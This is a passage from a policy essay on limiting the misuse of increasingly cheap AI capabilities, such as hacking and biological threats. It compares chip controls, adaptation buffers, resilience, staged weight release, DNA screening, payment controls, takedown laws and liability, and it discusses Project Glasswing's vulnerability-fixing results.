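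Others would regulate companies rather than models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest applying rules to companies that spend a great deal on AI research. A company could not then avoid its duties by training a model with slightly less compute. The rules could also cover its security, the models it uses only internally, and the small models it distils from large ones. SB 53 already does some of this, because its revenue test applies to the company and the safety frameworks it requires must cover internal use.

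Regulating companies works well for frontier models, since few organisations can afford to build them, but it does much less to control a fixed capability. A small firm that reproduces last year's hacking capabilities may spend far too little to be covered, and someone who fine-tunes a free model at home may not be a company. It may also be hard to enforce the rules against a foreign developer, even a large one.

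The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy suggests that governments may eventually need to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well as computing power. Regulating these could slow the fall in training requirements, but ideas are harder to track than data centres, and governments would have to restrict what scientists publish, including work that makes AI cheaper for hospitals and schools.

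The US framework tests what a model can do, so it does not have to set a threshold number of operations. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as a sturdier basis for oversight than Biden's order. A test of hacking ability can stay the same while the compute needed to pass it falls, so it suits a fixed capability much better than a training threshold does. But a model has to exist before anyone can test it, so a government still needs another way to know which training runs to watch.

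If the framework does leave out open-weight models, it gives up much of this advantage. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American ones, but that is a good reason to ignore them only if the target is the frontier rather than a particular hacking skill. GLM-5.3, the model behind Epoch AI's Firefox exploits, came out in the same month as the reported exemption. A voluntary American programme could not have made a Chinese company delay the release. But the US government can test such models once they are available, as its Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with GLM-5.2, and tell defenders what anyone can now do with them.

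## Using the delay and controlling what stays scarce

When a dangerous ability is about to become common, a government can try to stop its spread or use the remaining time to build defences. It can also control something else an attacker needs, such as a supplier or a way to collect money. People who study the misuse of AI disagree about how much to rely on each, although their proposals overlap more than their arguments.

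### Keeping the ability scarce

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for prevention. They want to keep terrorists and small hostile states from using AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and they borrow their methods from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control:

- Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and buyers would report every resale. Inspectors would check that the chips were where the records put them. A chip's built-in software could also shut it down if it crossed a border or if nobody renewed its permission to run.
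- Developers would guard their models' weights against hackers and disloyal staff. Countries would agree never to publish the weights of a model as skilled as an expert virologist.
- Hosted models would refuse dangerous requests, except from scientists whose identity and purpose the company had checked. Governments would test these safeguards.

The plan does not try to stop a superpower from stealing weights. Preventing such theft could take years and drive away the foreign researchers whom American companies depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues also think a published model may be much more dangerous than one a rival government has stolen, because terrorists can download it.

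Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for controlling chips on a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its test scores. This supports using chips to limit who can build the most advanced models, but it is no reason to expect chip controls to contain last year's abilities, which need less compute every year. They accept that prevention is not permanent, but say it would give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

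### Preparing for its arrival

Toner also fears terrorists having capable AI, but thinks a serious attempt to keep it from them indefinitely would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging". Governments should instead treat the time before an ability spreads as an adaptation buffer and prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do.

Developers can gain time by keeping a new model private before anyone publishes an equivalent, and researchers can gain time by predicting a dangerous ability earlier. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that ability had already begun. The Massachusetts laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit from AI, so the warning may have been early. An early warning is useful for defences that take years to build, but some of the money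 spent on them may go on a danger that arrives late or never.

To choose defences, Bernardi and colleagues follow the events that come after an ability has spread: someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. A government can intervene before each of these. In the case of an attack on a power grid:

- *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through agreements that let police pursue hackers abroad.
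- *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Power companies could share information about new attacks and use AI to detect them.
- *Remedy* limits the damage from a successful attack. Spare equipment and a repair plan would get the electricity back sooner.

These measures work whichever model the attacker used, and most would also help against an attacker who used no AI. But they cannot undo every harm. Patients may die when their hospital loses electricity, even if a repair plan later restores the power station.

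### The case against extraordinary measures

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should mainly rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They call a policy extraordinary to the extent that it takes effect before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. An emergency order against publishing a model's weights could meet all three criteria.

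Their main objection is that such a policy would keep expanding. If a government banned powerful open-weight models, people could still misuse hosted ones, so it would have to restrict those as well. It might then want to control what researchers publish. Nuclear controls could focus on enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known.

Governments have considered similarly broad restrictions before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

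Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that software developers have already come through one huge improvement in finding flaws. Fuzzers, which feed other software unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained a lot from them, partly because they had better access to their own code. But someone usually still needed the skill to exploit what a fuzzer found. GLM-5.3 itself wrote working exploits for Firefox, so the new tools remove that barrier.

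Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at risk. They say governments have neglected resilience because a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, while better defences need money from Congress, cooperation between agencies and work by thousands of local organisations. This is a problem for their own proposal, which depends on the government becoming good at something they say it does badly.

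### Where they really disagree

All three camps accept some delay. Kapoor and Narayanan call limits on chip exports a modest measure and think tests before release could give defenders time. Toner supports short delays to open releases, and says many people who argue for prevention turn out to want a delay of only a year or two. The camps mainly disagree about whether to try to hold a capability back after the delay.

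The answer depends partly on how long the delay can last. Toner wrote that an ability often takes only a couple of years to go from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a gaming chip. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most, which is close to what hacking tests found in 2026. They conclude that resilience is urgent. But a short delay limits preparation as well as prevention, because a hospital cannot replace all its old computers in five months.

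Suppose a defence takes 24 months to install and attackers get the new ability after five months. People are then exposed for 19 months. A policy that delays the attackers by another six months cuts this to 13. Even a temporary delay helps if somebody is installing the defence in the meantime. If nobody is, people are just as exposed when the delay ends as they would have been without it.

Some defences take far longer to install than others. A company can correct a line of code in an afternoon, but a new vaccine needs trials and factories. A delay of a few months may therefore help against hacking but be almost useless against an engineered disease, so a government might reasonably accept stricter controls for the disease.

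Hardware controls would also have to cover more people as a capability gets cheaper. Hendrycks and colleagues propose little more than tracking the chips in large data centres, and none of these writers wants checks on home computers.

### Why more effort can help attackers first

Cheaper tools help defenders as well as attackers. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. Their main example is the search for software flaws.

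Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and neither search affects which flaws the other side finds. The defender fixes everything it finds. Each flaw the attacker finds then has a D/N chance of being one the defender has already fixed, so the expected number the attacker can use is:

S = A × (1 − D/N)

With ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker has an average of 0.9 usable flaws, because the two sides have probably found different ones. If each finds five, the attacker has an average of 2.5. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

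A fall in price can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose each side's budget pays for finding half a flaw on average, which leaves the attacker with about 0.5 usable flaws. If the price of searching falls to a tenth, each side finds five and the attacker has 2.5 usable flaws, about five times as many. If the price then halves, both sides find all ten and the attacker has no usable flaws.

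The attacker also has to do more work as the defender finds more flaws. If the defender has found five of the ten, the attacker needs to find two to expect one that works, and if the defender has found nine, the attacker needs to find all ten.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It also appears in their model of an invasion. A small army cannot guard a whole border, so an attacker can concentrate its forces at a weak point. If both armies keep growing, the defender can eventually guard all of it. They think the pattern may apply to defence against drone swarms but probably not to missile defence.

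The software model is simple. It assumes that developers add no new flaws during the search. If both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts. The assumption that matters most in 2026 is that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only a share f of them in time, the formula becomes:

S = A × (1 − f × D/N)

The table shows how many usable flaws the attacker can expect when both sides search equally hard.

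| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Defender fixes all | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

If the defender fixes half or less of what it finds, the attacker keeps gaining until both sides have found everything. In that case, better searching alone never leads to the period when defenders benefit.

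Better models may not give defenders the advantage in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Doctors also have to treat patients one at a time, while a software company can send a fix to millions of computers.

### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of whether defenders can use a head start. In April 2026, the company gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public. It extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

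Organisations that owned the code could act quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Customers of another Anthropic tool used a weaker, publicly available model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software.

Fixing open-source software was much harder, because volunteers often maintain it. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security experts had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75. Each fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

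In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was withholding the details. This was partly because many reports were recent. Developers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and the programme was then only six weeks old.

The share was still no higher in November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that Anthropic had by then reported 5,087 open-source flaws of all severities, and that maintainers had released fixes for 629, or 12 percent. A widely quoted figure of 217, from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only flaws that Anthropic's public list marks as fixed. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and so has an interest in the argument, but even 629 is far below half of the flaws reported.

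Checking the reports takes the most time. Outside experts had examined 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws by November. Even if they had done all of that since April, the rest would take nearly three more years at that pace. Anthropic also sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. It had sent 1,129 of these by late May, and in October it opened a scanning service that open-source projects can opt into. VulnCheck says the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner, rated six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine.

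Anthropic's partners may have done much better. The company says Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). But companies often fix their own products without announcing it, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these flaws remain.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws that Anthropic had helped to discover, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the programme's success could also explain the low number, since developers usually publish a flaw only once they have a fix.

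A fix protects people only after they install it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to deal with known flaws in firewalls and similar devices, and fully dealt with only 54 percent of them during the year. Adding the two weeks it takes to write a fix gives about 46 days. The four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were therefore long enough to deal with a single flaw in a well-run organisation, but too short to deal with thousands of flaws that had to wait for an expert, then a volunteer and then a busy IT department.

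Publishing a fix also helps attackers, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiments showed. In October, PHP's maintainers gave a fix to the biggest users before publishing it. This works when a few companies run much of the software, but a maintainer cannot secretly warn millions of separate users.

Early access also requires a way to tell defenders from attackers, because both may ask a model for the same things. Anthropic now offers three levels of access to vetted customers. In one test of 50 hacking tasks, its safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users, 46 for customers with basic defensive access, and none for those allowed to run test attacks. The company therefore relies heavily on checking who its customers are. A large bank can pass this check easily, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose.

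### Holding back the weights

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available gradually, for example to a few testers first, then through a hosted service, and finally by publishing the weights. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size, publishing four sizes between February and November 2019. Two researchers published their own copy of the largest version in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the delay may have prevented very little.

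One developer's delay helps only until another publishes something similar. Suppose three companies plan to release the weights of equally capable models in months five, six and nine. If the first waits six more months, the public still gets the capability in month six, and defenders gain only one month. A longer delay needs an agreement among all the companies close to the frontier, including those in China.

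Delay hinders research. Scientists who want to examine a model's weights have to wait or ask the developer for permission, and the developer may prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Giving the weights to approved researchers first can help, but the weights can leak. Meta did this with its first Llama model in 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week.

Delay also reduces competition, so companies that sell closed models can charge more until a free alternative is available. A rule that delayed only open weights would therefore favour companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have argued for caution. A fixed end date would limit this advantage and give defenders a deadline.

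Whether a delay is worth its drawbacks depends on what defenders can do with the time. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that publication helps defence less when solutions are difficult to spread. A three-month delay could be valuable if engineers use it to fix a known set of flaws. It would do little about fake sexual images, because no software update can protect a person's face.

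### Screening DNA orders

Someone who uses AI to plan a biological attack still needs materials. Hendrycks and colleagues, Toner, and Kapoor and Narayanan all mention screening by companies that make DNA to order. The company compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a good reason for ordering it.

US rules from 2024 required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but did not cover other buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace these rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the EU. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, but attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't.

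Existing screening has also failed in tests. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless on their own, and some suppliers may have trusted the buyer because it appeared to be a real biosecurity organisation. Still, an attacker could exploit the same weakness by splitting an order among companies that don't share records.

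Suppliers can improve their screening as new threats appear. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The developers then updated the software, without anyone having to restrict the AI tools, and it caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

The control depends on DNA synthesis remaining a service. Some laboratories already own machines that make short pieces of DNA. If such machines become cheap and capable, suppliers will stop being a checkpoint, as photo shops did when people bought digital cameras. Governments could require manufacturers to build screening into the machines, which would be easier before millions of people own one.

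### Following the money

Even when phishing is cheap, a thief still has to collect the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost, which gives the recipient's bank a reason to look for money mules' accounts.

Victims have clearly benefited, since banks returned most of the money the rule covered in its first year. It is less clear that the rule reduces fraud. The banking association UK Finance reported that losses from this type of scam rose 12 percent in the first half of 2025, although the number of cases fell. Criminals can also persuade victims to buy cryptocurrency or send money abroad, which the rule does not cover.

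Ransomware gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, but they have to exchange it for ordinary money somewhere. Ransom payments fell by about a third in 2024, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, after police broke up major gangs and more victims refused to pay. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. A ban could make such targets less profitable, but it would harm a hospital that cannot restore its files without paying.

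Payment controls do nothing against people who aren't after money, such as terrorists or jealous former partners, because there are no profits for a bank to block.

### Abusive images, apps and sellers

Police cannot stop everyone with a graphics card from making fake nudes, but most of the harm comes from other people seeing them. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 the Act has also required websites that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

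The law gives victims a remedy even when nobody knows which model made the image. But the victim first has to find the image, and one shared in a private group chat may never be reported. Thousands of people can also copy an image in the 48 hours a website has to remove it. That deadline may lead websites to remove lawful pictures without checking the complaint.

Companies that supply these websites can sometimes do more. MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for fake pornography of real people, closed in May 2025 after it lost an important service provider. In the same month Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models designed to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. Users then copied thousands of those models to Hugging Face. The payment companies made the models harder to find and sell, but they could not remove the copies already on people's computers.

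App stores are another place to intervene, because many people who want a fake nude would rather use an app than set up a model themselves. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding apps that could digitally undress people, 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, although both companies had rules against them. The companies removed many of the apps after the report. They could have acted earlier, so the failure was in how they enforced their rules rather than in using app stores to limit access.

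Such controls restore some of the protection that the need for skill used to provide. A determined offender can still run a model offline, but a teenager acting on impulse may give up if there is no app to download. When many people commit a crime casually, stopping them can prevent much of the harm. The same controls would be far less useful against biological attacks, because a single determined person might be enough to carry one out.

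### Product rules and liability

Makers of software and connected devices are easier to regulate than attackers. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on most new connected products since April 2024. From December 2027, the EU's much stricter Cyber Resilience Act will ban the sale of connected products with known exploitable flaws and usually require companies to provide security updates for at least five years. The act's requirement that companies report flaws attackers are already using was due to start in September 2026.

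Glasswing showed that finding a flaw does not give anyone a reason to fix it, and these rules address that problem. It is too early to know how well the European law will work, but it will do little for equipment sold before the deadline. It also largely exempts volunteers who write free software, since fines might make them stop. Governments or companies that depend on such software would have to pay for its maintenance instead.

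Liability can encourage companies to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules treat software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injury, property damage or lost data caused by a defect. Failing to provide a necessary security update can count as a defect. The rules exempt free software supplied outside a business.

Hendrycks and colleagues would presume AI developers partly liable when someone uses their model to cause grave harm. This rule suits hosted models, because the company has records of the requests and can improve its safeguards. After an attack with an offline model, investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. If they did, a developer that had published the weights would be liable for copies it could no longer change. Few companies would accept that risk for a powerful model, so the rule could effectively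 ban publishing its weights, at least where courts could make the developer pay.
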